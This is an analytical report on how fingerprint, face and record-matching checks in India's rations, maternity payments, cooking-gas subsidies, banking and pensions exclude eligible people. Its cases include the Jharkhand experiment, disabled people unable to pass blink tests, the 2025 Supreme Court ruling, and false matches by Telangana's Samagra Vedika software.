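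Whether a stricter threshold is worthwhile depends on how many customers are impostors. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 customers are impostors and the rest are labourers. Introducing the check at a threshold of 40 would stop 99 impostors and refuse about 3,000 labourers. Raising the threshold from 50 to 60 would stop, on average, less than one more impostor and refuse about 12,000 more labourers.

Household size also matters, because any member on the card can usually collect the grain. If each adult has a one in ten chance of failing and the failures are unrelated, a household of four adults will be refused once in 10,000 visits, and a widow living alone once in ten. If her fingerprints are badly worn, she may fail every month, which a statewide average would not show. A network outage, however, stops all four adults in the larger household at once.

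### The Jharkhand experiment

Jharkhand, an eastern state with a large Adivasi population, made fingerprint checks compulsory in stages. The study by Muralidharan and colleagues covered 132 blocks, the administrative units below a district. The 87 treatment blocks got the checks first, and the others followed in May 2017. The main outcome was leakage, the gap between the grain the government sent to shops and the grain households said they received.

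On their own, the checks did not reduce leakage. They made collecting rations harder and shut some people out, especially in vulnerable groups. Jean Drèze and his co-authors accept this part of the study in their Ideas for India reply because it matches their June 2017 survey of 890 randomly selected households in 32 villages across eight districts. They described the survey's result as "pain without gain". Widows, older people and manual workers had the most trouble. The survey was much smaller than the study and had no randomly chosen comparison areas, but the finding is fairly secure because two different methods produced it.

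In the early 2000s, about 80–85% of the grain went missing. By early 2017, leakage in the areas without fingerprint checks was down to about 20%, and at most 3% of ration cards were fake. In much of the remaining theft, shopkeepers gave people less than they were due. Fingerprint checks can't detect this because they prove that a customer was in the shop but not how much rice she took home.

A second reform, called reconciliation, used the machines' records. Drèze and his co-authors give the example of a woman entitled to 20 kilograms of rice. If the records show that she did not collect it, the government sends her shopkeeper 20 kilograms less the next month, so he can no longer sell her share. But the government would also deduct any rice he gave to a widow whose fingerprints don't work. Before reconciliation, he could give her rice without a match and without losing any of his own supply.

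Jharkhand began reconciliation in July 2017 and applied it retroactively. According to the records, the average shop in the treatment blocks should have been holding more than 7.7 tonnes of undistributed grain, roughly a month's supply. Many shopkeepers had already disposed of some or all of it, but the government still cut deliveries in those blocks by about 38% on average. Cardholders bore 49% of the cut, and the rest reduced leakage. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people in the treatment blocks, or 13% of all beneficiaries there, received nothing. After four months of complaints from shopkeepers and cardholders, the state suspended the policy, then reinstated it in August 2018.

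Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that data from fingerprint checks can help reduce theft, and that reconciliation might have done less harm if the state had ignored old stocks. They point to the later blocks, where shops had built up at most two months of missing grain and the disruption was milder. Drèze and his co-authors call this speculative. They also argue that reconciliation needs a complete record of sales rather than a fingerprint, and that smart cards could provide that record more reliably.

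The second argument seems stronger than the first. Disruption was milder in the later blocks, which is some evidence that old stocks made matters worse. But ignoring old stocks would not have helped the widow, because her shopkeeper would still lose rice by serving her. It would help her if he could record the sale without a match and still receive her share of rice the next month. Dishonest shopkeepers could misuse this exception, so someone would have to check how often each shop used it.

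The clearest evidence on caste comes from cancelled ration cards. In March 2017, Jharkhand's most senior civil servant announced that cards not linked to Aadhaar would become void on 5 April. The state later listed the cancellation of "fake" cards among its achievements, though its figures ranged from 300,000 to 1.16 million. In survey data from the experiment, most of the unlinked cards belonged to real households, which tended to be poorer, less educated and of lower caste than the rest. The family of Santoshi Kumari, an 11-year-old girl who died in September 2017 after prolonged hunger, had lost its card in this way.

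The cancellations disproportionately affected lower-caste households, but the finding does not separate caste from poverty and schooling. Drèze and his co-authors also do not give the rates needed to calculate a disparity ratio.

### Verifying everyone on the card

The national government has since begun requiring every person on a ration card to have a fingerprint or iris scanned at a ration shop, as part of its electronic verification (eKYC) drive. The food ministry reasoned that only one member of each family normally gives a fingerprint, so the other names might include duplicates or people who were not entitled. The monthly check does have this gap, but closing it removes the protection larger households had from needing only one member to pass. If each person has a 5% chance of failing, a family of five has a 23% chance that at least one member will fail.

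On 25 March 2025, the ministry gave states until the end of April to finish eKYC and warned that they might otherwise lose grain and subsidies. When it set this deadline, 75.7% of cardholders had completed eKYC, IDR reported, which left nearly 200 million people with about five weeks. The completion rate was 98.2% in Karnataka and 6.6% in Delhi. Fingerprints cannot differ that much between two places, so most of the people who hadn't completed eKYC had probably never been asked or had not yet gone, rather than tried and failed.

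Odisha started its checks in August 2024, hoping to remove more than 5 million fake cards. It repeatedly extended its deadline and "temporarily suspended" rice for more than 2 million eligible people who had not complied.

Migrant workers had particular difficulty. A June 2024 order allowed them to verify at any ration shop in the country, but LibTech India's interviews in 2025 showed how this could fail. A painter in Mumbai found a shop but was sent back to his village in Jharkhand. A construction worker in Tripura completed the scan, but her home state's website never showed it. A security guard in Bangalore travelled back to Odisha because he feared losing his ration, and worried that he would lose his job for being away. The ministry also has an app that uses a face scan and a one-time password, which helps people who own a smartphone and have linked the right number to Aadhaar.

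States deleted 24.9 million ration cards between 2020 and early December 2025, leaving about 203 million, according to Outlook India's *Government Deleted 2.49 Crore Ration Cards In Five Years* (2025). The minister responsible told parliament that most of the deleted cards were duplicates or belonged to people who were ineligible, had died, had moved away permanently or had an eKYC mismatch. She said that the purpose was "proper targeting" and that the central government had received no complaints of wrongful deletion.

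There is a reasonable case for clearing the lists. A card in a dead person's name gives a shopkeeper grain to sell, and the law limits how many people the programme covers, so a duplicate can take the place of someone entitled to food. But the minister did not give a number for each reason, and an eKYC mismatch is very different from a death. Jharkhand also called its unlinked cards fake before researchers found that most belonged to real households. The lack of complaints is weak evidence too, since one volunteer forum in Mumbai told Outlook India that it received hundreds of requests for help every month.

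The yearly figures also don't support the opposite claim, that eKYC caused most of the deletions. Deletions peaked at 6.4 million in 2022, before the ministry's strictest deadlines, and fell from 4.9 million in 2024 to 4.1 million in the first eleven months of 2025.

Individual cases are just as hard to interpret. Sakina Begum, who sells plastic cutlery from her home in Mumbai, visited her ration shop three times before the eKYC identity check worked in July 2025. She then learned that her card had been cancelled, but the shopkeeper did not know why. She earns about ₹5,000 a month, or ₹60,000 a year, which is ₹1,000 above the urban limit for an ordinary ration card in Maharashtra. Yet she held the type of card meant for the very poorest. The cause could have been the identity check, the income rule or a clerical error, and she needed to know which before she could contest the cancellation.

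Sameet Panda, a right-to-food campaigner who co-wrote the IDR article, wants states to publish the list of cancelled cards with the reason for each. Researchers could then draw a random sample, visit the households and ask their caste. Publishing names carries privacy risks, but an independent team could do the same work with confidential access to the list.

The drive can also keep women from collecting grain when they don't have a phone with them. A shopkeeper near Pune said women could not collect it without a one-time password, and many families share a single phone, which may be elsewhere when the code arrives.

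### Face checks for pregnant women and mothers

Anganwadis distribute packets of food, called take-home rations, to pregnant women, new mothers and children under three. In March 2025, the government told parliament's upper house that the programme had "no entry barriers" (Rajya Sabha, 2025). On 30 May, the women's ministry ordered face checks for these rations, according to The News Minute's *Facial recognition on Poshan app*. The checks became compulsory on 1 July, according to Down To Earth's *Mandatory facial recognition for women's nutrition scheme sparks fears of exclusion*.

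The face check runs on Poshan Tracker, the phone app in which anganwadi workers record meals, attendance and children's growth. A worker first registers a woman with a photograph and Aadhaar eKYC. When the woman comes for food, the worker scans her face and the app compares it with the stored image. In BOOM's *When a face scan decides who eats and who keeps their job*, a worker asks a woman to blink and to pull her scarf over her head, as in the earlier photograph. Decode, a BOOM project, described another worker who spent ten minutes on one woman while a queue formed. The woman had to remove her headscarf, wipe off sweat and move towards the light before the app accepted her.

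Faces change more than fingerprints do, and the faces of women in this programme may be changing quickly. Decode found that some women had been refused food because pregnancy or illness had altered their appearance since their identity photographs were taken years earlier. The checks later spread to children aged three to six. Decode reports that if a child has no Aadhaar number, the app uses a parent's identity, usually the mother's, so a failed match can exclude the child from the programme as well.

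Official figures show that enrolment grew quickly. About 75% of eligible people, or 36.9 million, had completed face capture and eKYC by August 2025, according to New Kerala's *Face capturing, e-KYC completed for 75.12 per cent of eligible beneficiaries*. Deccan Herald's *2.79 crore Anganwadi kids avail benefits of take home ration scheme* reported that by December the ministry put the figure at 91.38%, but only 52.68% had received rations through the system.

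These December percentages do not match the counts published with them. The ministry reported 27.9 million recipients out of 47.3 million eligible people, which is 59%. Depending on which figures are right, between 41% and 47% of those eligible had not received food through the face check.

BOOM's *AI facial recognition is denying food to pregnant women across India* presents the shortfall alongside authentication failures that left thousands of women and children without food. The refusals are well documented, but they may explain only part of the shortfall. Some centres may have had no food to distribute, some women may not have come, and some workers may have handed out packets without using the app. To distinguish these causes, the ministry would need to publish how many women attempted the check, how many failed every attempt and how many of those still received food.

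Poshan Tracker had 89.3 million people registered by May 2026, and more than 55 million had received food for at least 15 days, according to an official statement reported in IANS's *‘Poshan Tracker’ logs 8.93 crore beneficiaries, achieves nationwide coverage* (2026). These figures cover the wider nutrition programme, and the statement doesn't include the number of failed face checks. According to the statement, the ministry wanted the app because workers had kept 11 paper registers, which delayed decisions, and had no system for confirming who received the food.

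In remote Adivasi areas, the check may fail before the face scan begins. *In Andhra’s tribal Anganwadis, digital apps are adding to workers’ burdens* (Della Lena and Crispino, 2026) draws on interviews with seven anganwadi staff in a hilly district of Andhra Pradesh. One worker travelled up to three kilometres at her own expense to find a signal, while her helper looked after the children. The app also sends a one-time password to the woman's phone, but many people there have no phone or no Aadhaar number. Some eligible women had stopped coming. They would not appear in any count of failed scans, so the failure rate in such a district could be low just because the women most likely to fail no longer come.

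The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, has filed a Right to Information request about safeguards for women whose scans fail, Scroll reported. The foundation suggests home visits or confirmation by neighbours as simpler ways to verify identity. Both would work without a signal, but a woman on bad terms with her neighbours might prefer a face scan to relying on them.

### Audits of face software on Indian faces

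Most published audits of face software on Indian faces test a different task from the one Poshan Tracker performs. In *Cinderella's shoe won't fit Soundarya*, Jain and Parsheera (2021) ran photographs of Indian faces through four commercial tools that find a face and guess the person's gender and age. All the tools misjudged women's gender more often than men's, and the worst was wrong for 14.68% of women. Depending on the tool, 14.3% to 42.2% of age estimates were off by more than ten years.

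Another 2021 audit, *Two-Face*, suggests that the results depend heavily on the tool and picture quality. On clear photographs of Indian faces, gender detection accuracy differed between men and women by more than 10 percentage points for Face++, less than 4 for Amazon's tool and not at all for Microsoft's. When the researchers added noise resembling newsprint, Amazon's tool became far worse on men, with a gap of 58 points, while Face++ became worse on women. Anganwadi workers take photographs in dim rooms on basic phones, so tests on clear portraits may be a poor guide to the results they get.

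*Breaking the Global North Stereotype* (2024) tested facial recognition tools on photographs of cricketers from several countries. Accuracy on unaltered pictures ranged from 87.48% for the weakest tool to 98.22% for Microsoft's. The commercial tools' accuracy differed between men and women by about 3 to nearly 10 percentage points for players from richer countries, and by more for players from the Global South.

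Guessing gender is a different task from verifying identity, so software could mistake a woman for a man and still correctly match her to her own photograph. These audits show that some commercial tools handled Indian women's faces less well, but they do not provide a false rejection rate for Poshan Tracker.

*Analysis of Gender Inequality In Face Recognition Accuracy* (Albiero, Krishnapriya and colleagues, 2020) compared similarity scores for men and women in sets of African-American, Caucasian and Asian faces. Two pictures of the same woman tended to score lower than two pictures of the same man, while pictures of two different women tended to score higher than those of two different men. With one similarity threshold for everyone, women would face more false rejections and more false acceptances. Lowering the threshold for women would reduce false rejections but increase false acceptances.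 The difference between men and women remained when the researchers used only neutral expressions, level poses or faces with no hair or hat over the forehead.

That study is six years old and did not test Indian women as a group, so its results cannot be applied directly to the app. Even if the app were equally accurate for everyone, the burden of these checks would fall mostly on women, because the adults who collect take-home rations are pregnant women and new mothers. The most useful test would compare failure rates among those women by age, skin tone, stage of pregnancy and type of phone.

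### Blocked maternity payments

The maternity scheme pays cash into a bank account. After the woman proves her identity, the payment system looks up the account linked to her Aadhaar number in a list kept by the National Payments Corporation of India. If her number is not on the list, the system cannot pay her. Rural workers who receive their wages through Aadhaar depend on the same link.

The two problems are counted separately in figures presented to parliament in August 2026. Kshatriya (2026), in *Gujarat*, reports that 93,572 women in the state had not received benefits because their Aadhaar number had no bank account mapped to it, and 60,108 had failed a fingerprint or face check. The total is 153,680, but some women may be in both groups. Across India, 613,633 beneficiaries had no mapped bank account and 529,554 had failed biometric checks.

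More accurate face recognition would therefore leave the larger group waiting. These women need a bank to link the account, which may mean a trip to a branch late in pregnancy or with a newborn. The figures also don't include how many women eventually got their money or how long they waited. A payment meant to cover food and rest during pregnancy is much less useful if it arrives a year after the birth.

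Gujarat separately recorded 75,437 rejections out of about 1.26 million instalment applications from the 2023–24 financial year to 5 August 2026. More than two-thirds of the rejections came in 2024–25. The ministry says reasons include ineligibility and incorrect documents. Because one woman can apply for several instalments, a failure rate cannot be calculated from these figures and the count of women who failed a check.

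### Cooking gas

In September 2026, the petroleum ministry extended biometric checks to cooking gas. From 1 October, households had to verify their identity through Aadhaar before booking a subsidised refill, according to IANS's *Aadhaar authentication mandatory for subsidised LPG refills from Oct 1* (2026). The ministry wanted to remove duplicate connections and stop businesses from using cylinders meant for homes. A fingerprint or face match can help remove duplicates, but it does less to stop businesses from using household cylinders, because a verified customer can still sell hers to a restaurant.

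The design avoids some of the ration shop's difficulties because customers verify once instead of every month, and they can do it at the door when a cylinder arrives, at a distributor's showroom or in a phone app. Moneycontrol Hindi's *LPG Subsidy* (2026) reported that 89.9% of the country's 274.3 million household gas customers had verified by 19 September. The remaining customers, about 27.7 million, had less than two weeks left to do so. Some may have stopped using their connection or decided against verifying, while others may have tried and failed.

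People who decline the biometric check can still buy gas at the market price. Burt (2026), in *Aadhaar biometrics rule for subsidies effectively makes India's digital ID mandatory*, questions how voluntary Aadhaar remains under such a rule. A well-off family that refuses pays more for gas, while a poor family whose fingerprints fail may have to go back to cooking with wood.

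## Identity checks that disabled people cannot pass

A woman who cannot close her eyes will fail a blink test every time, whereas a labourer whose fingerprint fails one month may pass the next. More accurate matching software will not help her. Banks, phone companies, pension funds and stockbrokers all verify new customers electronically, so a single step that a person cannot complete can shut them out of many services.

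### How a remote face check works

An app usually starts by showing an outline on the screen and asking the customer to put their face inside it. The software looks for the eyes, nose and mouth, and rejects the picture if it is too dark or the face is tilted or partly hidden.

The customer then takes a liveness test, which is meant to catch a fraudster holding up a photograph or playing a video. Che (2026), in *Facial Differences and Biometric Identity Check Barriers*, distinguishes active tests, which ask the customer to blink, smile or turn their head, from passive ones, which only analyse the image. A common way to detect a blink is to mark points around each eye and divide the eye's height by its width in every frame. The ratio drops sharply and recovers when someone blinks. If scarring holds the eyelids open or shut, the ratio stays flat, as it would for a photograph.

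The software only then compares the face with the picture on an identity document or in the Aadhaar database, using a match threshold. The customer may also have to sign on paper or on the screen, enter a one-time password within 30 seconds, or read out a code.

Someone who fails the framing or liveness step never reaches the comparison, so the matching software's false rejection rate leaves them out. A false rejection rate for the liveness test does count people who fail that test, but it can hide how often people with facial differences are rejected. An iProov product had a false rejection rate of 0.14% in laboratory certification tests, but Che notes that the certificate gives no separate results for this group. In a test of 10,000 people, 14 rejections would produce that rate, even if those 14 were the only people in the sample with facial differences.

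Che also cites a survey by Face Equality International, an alliance of charities, in which 58% of respondents who had tried airport passport gates said the gates worked only sometimes, occasionally or never. People who had trouble with the gates may have been more likely to respond, and the survey did not test Indian banking apps. Still, the gap between 58% and 0.14% is a good reason to test these products on people with facial differences.

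### Where the checks stop people

A blind customer often cannot get past the first step, because most apps do not announce whether the phone is too high or the room too dark. They may also be unable to tell the front of a document from the back, or to read a code on the screen. A sighted relative could help, but the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, prohibits prompting during these checks, and a bank may reject the application if it notices any. When an employee takes the photograph in person, the rules also forbid anyone else in the frame.

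The signature is another obstacle for many blind people, who use a thumbprint because they cannot sign the same way twice. In *Pragya Prasun and Others v. Union of India and Others* (Supreme Court of India, 2025), the petitioners told the judges that digital KYC providers accepted a picture of a signature but that none accepted a picture of a thumbprint.

An acid attack can destroy a person's eyelids and change the shape of her face. A survivor may therefore be unable to blink when an identity check requires it. Even if she gets past that step, her face may no longer match a photograph taken before the attack. An alternative to blinking solves only the first problem. For the second, she needs a new photograph on file or a person who can approve her application.

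Leprosy can cause the same person to fail several identity checks. The disease damages nerves and can scar the eye, and people who have had it may lose fingers, feeling in their hands or the ability to close their eyes. Someone with these injuries may have no usable fingerprint, fail an iris scan and be unable to blink. By contrast, someone who has lost fingers in an accident may still be able to use an iris or face scan.

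People with intellectual disabilities may find the instructions difficult to follow. An app might tell them to turn left, hold still, blink twice and enter a code before it expires, then restart the check without explaining what went wrong. The Supreme Court recognised that complicated screens exclude people with intellectual or learning disabilities, and that taking a precise selfie may be impossible for someone with limited movement. But its most detailed directions concern blindness and facial injuries, which were the petitioners' disabilities.

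### The Supreme Court case

In July 2023, Pragya Prasun, an acid attack survivor, went to an ICICI Bank branch to open an account. The staff insisted that she blink, according to NDTV's *She Could Not Blink For Bank KYC*. A liveness test is meant to show that a real person is present, and Prasun was in the branch with the staff. She told Mint that the bank did not reply to her on social media until 25,000 people had signed her online petition. She eventually got her account.

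Prasun and other survivors petitioned the Supreme Court in 2024, describing similar trouble buying SIM cards. The court heard their case together with one brought by Amar Jain, a blind corporate lawyer. "You need to blink an eye when you do your E-KYC," he told Scroll.

The regulators' replies showed that no regulator had made blinking compulsory. The RBI's rules required a "live photograph" and varied questions during video calls. The markets regulator, SEBI, listed nodding and facial expressions among the signs of life that the firms it regulates could use. No rule defined liveness, so companies devised their own tests, and many chose blinking.

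The RBI replied that the government's money-laundering rules set the digital KYC process and that it could not amend them. The telecom regulator said that customer verification was a matter for the Department of Telecommunications. The department had ended paper-based checks for new phone connections from 1 January 2024, then restored them for disabled customers in March after Prasun complained.

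Several regulators also pointed out that customers could verify their identity offline. The petitioners replied that many companies refused to offer this even when the rules required it. Others sent blind customers to an office, but a digital-only company may not have one near the customer's home.

On 30 April 2025, Justices J.B. Pardiwala and R. Mahadevan ruled for the petitioners in both cases, on two main grounds. The first was the Rights of Persons with Disabilities Act 2016, which obliges the government to ensure "reasonable accommodation", meaning the adjustments disabled people need to exercise their rights equally, unless the burden would be disproportionate. The act also protects equal access to loans and control over one's own finances, and it covers acid attack survivors as well as blind people. In an earlier case, the same judges had called the act a "super-statute" and held that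 denying rights under it violates the constitution.

The judges also relied on Article 21 of the constitution, which protects life and personal liberty. Indian courts have long read it to include a life with dignity. The judges reasoned that people now reach banks, health care and welfare mainly through digital systems, so a person shut out of those systems cannot live with dignity or take an equal part in public life. They therefore held that digital access is part of the right to life and liberty. They extended the government's duty to rural residents, older people, poorer communities and linguistic minorities.

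The court issued 20 directions. The ones that most directly affect identity checks were:

- The RBI must tell banks and other financial firms to adopt alternatives to blinking, and make clear that they can verify customers by video without it.
- Firms must accept images of thumbprints, and phone companies must keep a paper process.
- Authorities must set up human review of rejected applications, with a named official who can override the software.
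- Firms must undergo regular accessibility audits and include blind people when they test new apps.
- Customer forms must record the type and percentage of a person's disability.
- Customers who have passed one firm's check must be able to share the result with others through a central registry.

Human review could help the widest range of people, because nobody has to anticipate each particular injury. A different liveness test may exclude other people instead. For example, replacing a blink with a turn of the head helps a woman with damaged eyelids but not a man with a paralysed neck.

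The ruling left open how much extra fraud risk a bank must accept to accommodate a customer. The judges did not have to decide this because the regulators did not dispute the petitioners' grievances. The court's directions also had no deadlines.

### Regulators and banks since the ruling

The first official responses were short. The Department of Telecommunications' *Implementation of Hon'ble Supreme Court Judgment dated 30.04.2025* (2025), issued on 13 May, told operators to follow the judgment but did not explain how. SEBI's circular of 23 May, reproduced in the National Stock Exchange of India's *Accessibility and Inclusiveness of Digital KYC to Persons with Disabilities* (2025), referred firms to a revised list of frequently asked questions.

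In August, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) amended its rules to say that a liveness check "shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs". It also barred firms from rejecting an application "without application of mind" and required the official concerned to record the reason. A recorded reason gives a refused customer something to challenge, but the official who records it may be the one who made the decision, so this falls short of the independent power to override that the court ordered. The same amendment added Aadhaar face authentication to the permitted methods, which gave banks another check that many blind people cannot complete alone.

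A separate RBI circular, *Compliance with Hon'ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (Reserve Bank of India), told firms to take "appropriate measures" to comply. The RBI has since marked the circular as withdrawn, which does not cancel the Supreme Court's order. The withdrawal may be administrative, since the RBI replaced thousands of old circulars with consolidated rules in November 2025.

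A later rule change could spare people from repeated checks. Saraf and Partners' *RBI issues amendment Directions on Know Your Customer (KYC) norms* (2026) explains that a bank need not verify a customer's identity again if it relies on a current, compliant record from the central registry. After one successful application, someone like Prasun could then open accounts at other banks without repeating the check, but the change does not help people who have never passed one.

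SEBI went furthest on audits. It gave firms until 30 April 2026 to complete an accessibility audit and until 31 July to fix the problems, according to TaxGuru. On 31 July, it extended both deadlines to 31 October, as the National Stock Exchange of India told its members in *Extension of timelines with respect to compliance of Digital Accessibility Circulars* (2026). Some firms had therefore probably not finished even the audit 15 months after the ruling.

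How much has changed for customers is hard to tell. In December 2025, Mint spoke to disabled people about the hurdles they still faced and found that "significant gaps remain". IDR's *Do banks account for persons with disabilities?* reports that financial firms do not record which users are disabled and need not publish how well they comply with accessibility rules. A firm may therefore see that customers abandon its app at the blink test but not know why.

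Pressure to prevent fraud could also make the checks stricter. The Supreme Court is hearing a case about "digital arrest", a scam in which criminals pose as police on video calls and frighten people into sending money. India recorded 21,928 complaints in the first eight months of 2026, involving more than ₹6.47 billion. In October, Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court seeks bank liability for digital arrest fraud losses* (2026) reported that the RBI was expected to issue revised KYC guidelines by 30 November and that the court wanted to see the draft first. Better checks could make it harder for scammers to open accounts for the stolen money. They do less to stop the scam itself, because the real account holder makes the payment. Every new test also needs an alternative for people who cannot perform it.

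### Aadhaar's exception procedure

None of the court's 20 directions names the authority that runs Aadhaar, although the petitioners had complained that its biometric devices do not read out what is on the screen. Without audio, a blind woman cannot check what the operator has typed before she puts her finger on the scanner.

Aadhaar has official exceptions for enrolment and for later checks. Someone without usable fingerprints can enrol with iris scans alone, and someone without usable irises can enrol with fingerprints alone. A person with neither can enrol with a photograph and personal details. The operator records in the software which biometrics are missing and takes a photograph that shows this, and a supervisor approves the record. In December 2023, the government said about 2.9 million people had received Aadhaar numbers under such exceptions.

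It released that figure after the case of Josymol Jose, a woman in Kerala who was born without fingers and could not get an Aadhaar number. An iris scan would have been enough, but the operator had not used the exception procedure. Officials enrolled her at home after a minister intervened. The procedure often works, as the total shows, but in cases like hers it can depend on whether the operator knows about it. There is no matching count of people whom operators turned away.

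Even after a person enrols and gets an Aadhaar number, a ration shop or pension office may ask for a fingerprint. If it doesn't match, staff are supposed to try other methods before accepting the Aadhaar card itself. According to SCC Online, Rakesh Dwivedi, a lawyer defending Aadhaar in the Supreme Court's 2018 hearings, said that people could show their card and number if authentication failed, and that official circulars forbade turning anyone away for this reason. When the discussion turned to upgrading the technology, the opposing lawyer Kapil Sibal asked what would happen in the meantime.

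The *State of Aadhaar* report found that many people left ration shops without their rations after a failed check, which suggests that staff often ignore the exception. The figures cover everyone whose check failed, so they do not show how often this happens to disabled people. A person with no fingerprints would need the exception at every visit, and so would depend on the shopkeeper's goodwill far more than someone whose scan occasionally fails.

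In 2026, Amar Jain returned to the Supreme Court because many blind and low-vision people still could not complete Aadhaar face authentication on a phone without help. He argued that relying on other people for the check deprived blind users of privacy and independence. On 16 November, the court warned the central government and the Aadhaar authority that they could face contempt proceedings unless they provided a detailed response and a fixed timeline (Mohanty, 2026, *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication*).

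Disabled people are also challenging other kinds of identity check in court. Bakshi (2026), in *NEET-UG*, reported that on 21 September the Supreme Court would hear a disabled candidate's request for alternative verification in the national medical entrance exam. Simte (2025), in *Access Denied?*, notes that the 2025 judgment does not directly address labourers with worn fingerprints or older people whose irises no longer scan, though he thinks its reasoning could support future claims. Many of these people are not legally disabled, so they would have to rely mainly on the right to life.

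### Disability cards and pensions

The government's disability identity card, the UDID card, records the type and percentage of a person's disability after a medical assessment. Applicants need an Aadhaar number or proof that they have applied for one. An operator who wrongly refuses to enrol a woman without fingers in Aadhaar may therefore also delay the card that would prove her disability.

The card could also become a barrier to the new alternatives. If a phone shop offers its paper process only to customers with a certificate, it will turn away most disabled people, who have none. For many checks, a certificate should not be necessary. An employee can see that a customer has no fingers, and a customer who cannot blink can ask for another test.

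Legal definitions can exclude people too. Until May 2026, the disability law covered acid attack survivors only if they were disfigured, which left out people who had been forced to swallow acid and had mainly internal injuries. Roy reported in *Acid attack survivors with internal injuries now covered by disability law* that the government changed this after an order from the Supreme Court. The change helps these survivors claim disability benefits, though many of them could probably already pass a face check.

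Many pensioners must also prove every year that they are still alive. They can submit this proof, called a "life certificate", online with a fingerprint, iris or face scan. The check helps stop payments from continuing after a death, but a failed scan is very weak evidence that a pensioner has died. If a bedridden person's scan fails, they may have to make a difficult trip to an office unless an official visits them. Disability pensions can also stop for reasons unrelated to biometrics, such as an error in Haryana's family database.

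No published figures show how many disabled pensioners fail these scans, how many then use an exception, or how many lose payments. The maternity scheme's counts of failed checks do not list disabled women separately either. The documented refusals show that the problem exists, but not whether it affects thousands or millions of people.

No data exist on how disability combines with gender, caste or rural residence in any of these checks. There are reasons to expect larger gaps for disabled women and disabled people in villages. Rural women are much less likely than rural men to own a phone, so a one-time password is a less reliable fallback for them. A trip to a bank branch usually takes longer from a village. Most recorded victims of acid attacks in India are women. Disabled Dalit and Adivasi applicants may meet less helpful officials, but nobody has compared them with other disabled people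 of similar means, so even the direction of any caste difference is unknown.

Banks already know their customers' sex and address, so they could provide some of the missing figures if they also recorded disability, as the Supreme Court ordered. They would have to ask about disability at the start of the application, because a question on the final form would not reach applicants who give up at the blink test.

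## Matching records to decide who is eligible for welfare

A fingerprint or face check establishes who a person is, but a state also needs to know about her income, land, vehicles and family to decide whether she is poor enough for subsidised grain or a pension. Different offices hold that information in separate databases, and several states now use software to join them. A woman can pass every identity check and still lose her rations because the software has linked her family to someone else's car.

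### How entity resolution works

Entity resolution software decides whether records in different databases refer to the same person. Many Indian databases share no common identity number, so the software has to compare names, addresses and any other details both files contain. One man may appear as "N Radha Murali Krishna" in one file and "N Radha Muralee Krishna" in another. Amnesty International, which studied the version used in the southern state of Telangana, divides the process into three stages.

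The software first cleans the records and groups those that might belong to the same person. Telangana's government had over 380 million records, and comparing each with every other would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons. The software therefore compares only records within a group, such as those of people with similar names in one district. If a clerk entered the wrong district in one of a man's two records, the software may never compare them.

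It then scores each remaining pair on how similar the names, addresses and other details are, and counts pairs that score above a threshold as matches.

Finally, the software gathers matched pairs into clusters and treats each cluster as one person. This can link records that don't match each other directly. Suppose "Syed Ali" matches "Syed H. Ali", which in turn matches "Syed Hyder Ali". A simple clustering method would put all three together, even if the first and last scored too low to match each other. A car registered to one of them would then count against all three.

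Bismillah Bee is a 67-year-old widow who peels garlic for a living in a Hyderabad slum. Her family lost its ration card in 2016, and officials took until 2021 to reject her renewal application, saying the family owned a car. According to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), the software had matched her husband, Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. He was dying of mouth cancer while she went from office to office to explain that they had no car.

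Nobody outside the government and its supplier knows what score the two men received or which details matched. All of Telangana's databases include names and addresses, but only some include fathers' names and dates of birth. The fewer kinds of detail two files both contain, the more the match depends on the name, and the other man's name includes every part of Syed Ali's.

With help from a local non-profit, Bee found the car's registration number and traced its owner. Officials agreed that the software had made a mistake, but then told her that her family's income was too high, which was also untrue. She still had no card in January 2024.

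### Setting the match threshold

A ration-shop customer needs her fingerprint to match, so a strict matching threshold shuts out genuine people. When software searches records for hidden wealth, a family loses its food if it is matched, so a loose threshold risks cutting off families who have been confused with someone else.

The invented figures below are for 100,000 families with ration cards, of whom 2,000 own a car and are therefore ineligible.

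| Threshold | Car owners found | Other families wrongly tagged | Share of tagged families without a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1,900 | 4,900 | 72% |
| 80 | 1,700 | 980 | 37% |
| 90 | 1,200 | 196 | 14% |

At 70, the software finds nearly every car owner, but most of the families it tags have no car. Families without cars are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more wrong tags than correct ones.

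Telangana's government says that a vehicle or house is assigned to the wrong person in under 5% of all cases. At a threshold of 70, the software wrongly tags 4.9% of all families, but these make up about 72% of the families it tags. An official could therefore truthfully quote an error rate below 5% even if most of the tags were wrong. The government's figure can't be interpreted without knowing what it counts as a case, for example every family or only those tagged.

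Developers often choose a threshold by weighting each kind of error and finding the setting with the lowest weighted total. If a wrongful exclusion counts as much as a missed car owner, the best threshold in the table is 90, with 996 errors, compared with 1,280 at 80 and 5,000 at 70. If the state counts only the money it loses to ineligible families, wrongful exclusions have no weight and 70 looks best. Amnesty argues that governments have a reason to drift toward lower thresholds because they need to show savings that justify the software. This incentive is plausible, but Telangana's actual threshold is not public.

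As with eKYC, larger families are more likely to be wrongly excluded, because one member's false match can disqualify everyone on the card. Each extra database adds another chance of error.

### Samagra Vedika

Telangana's system is called Samagra Vedika. Posidex Technologies, a private company, built it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police, who wanted profiles of people of interest. The state tried it on the food programme the same year and by 2018 was using it for most welfare schemes. It draws on up to 30 databases.

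A false link does less harm in a police inquiry if a detective checks it before acting. The welfare version had a similar safeguard, since officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but many deferred to it. Officials in several states told a journalist from The Reporters' Collective, an investigative newsroom, that they rejected anyone the software classed as rich, arguing that people hide their wealth (The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich a living man dead*).

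The food programme excluded families on several grounds that the software could search for. A family could not own a four-wheeled vehicle or a business such as a shop, and no member could have a regular job. The family's annual income had to be below ₹150,000 in villages or ₹200,000 in cities.

Between 2014 and 2019, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The food programme did not start using the Samagra Vedika software until 2016, though reports often attribute all the cancellations to it. The state also told the Supreme Court that the cancellations were part of a national exercise. The total therefore does not show how many families lost cards because of the software.

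Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, defended the system, saying in-person checks had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. He said several departments had tested Samagra Vedika on samples and found "very high levels of accuracy", but the state has not published those tests.

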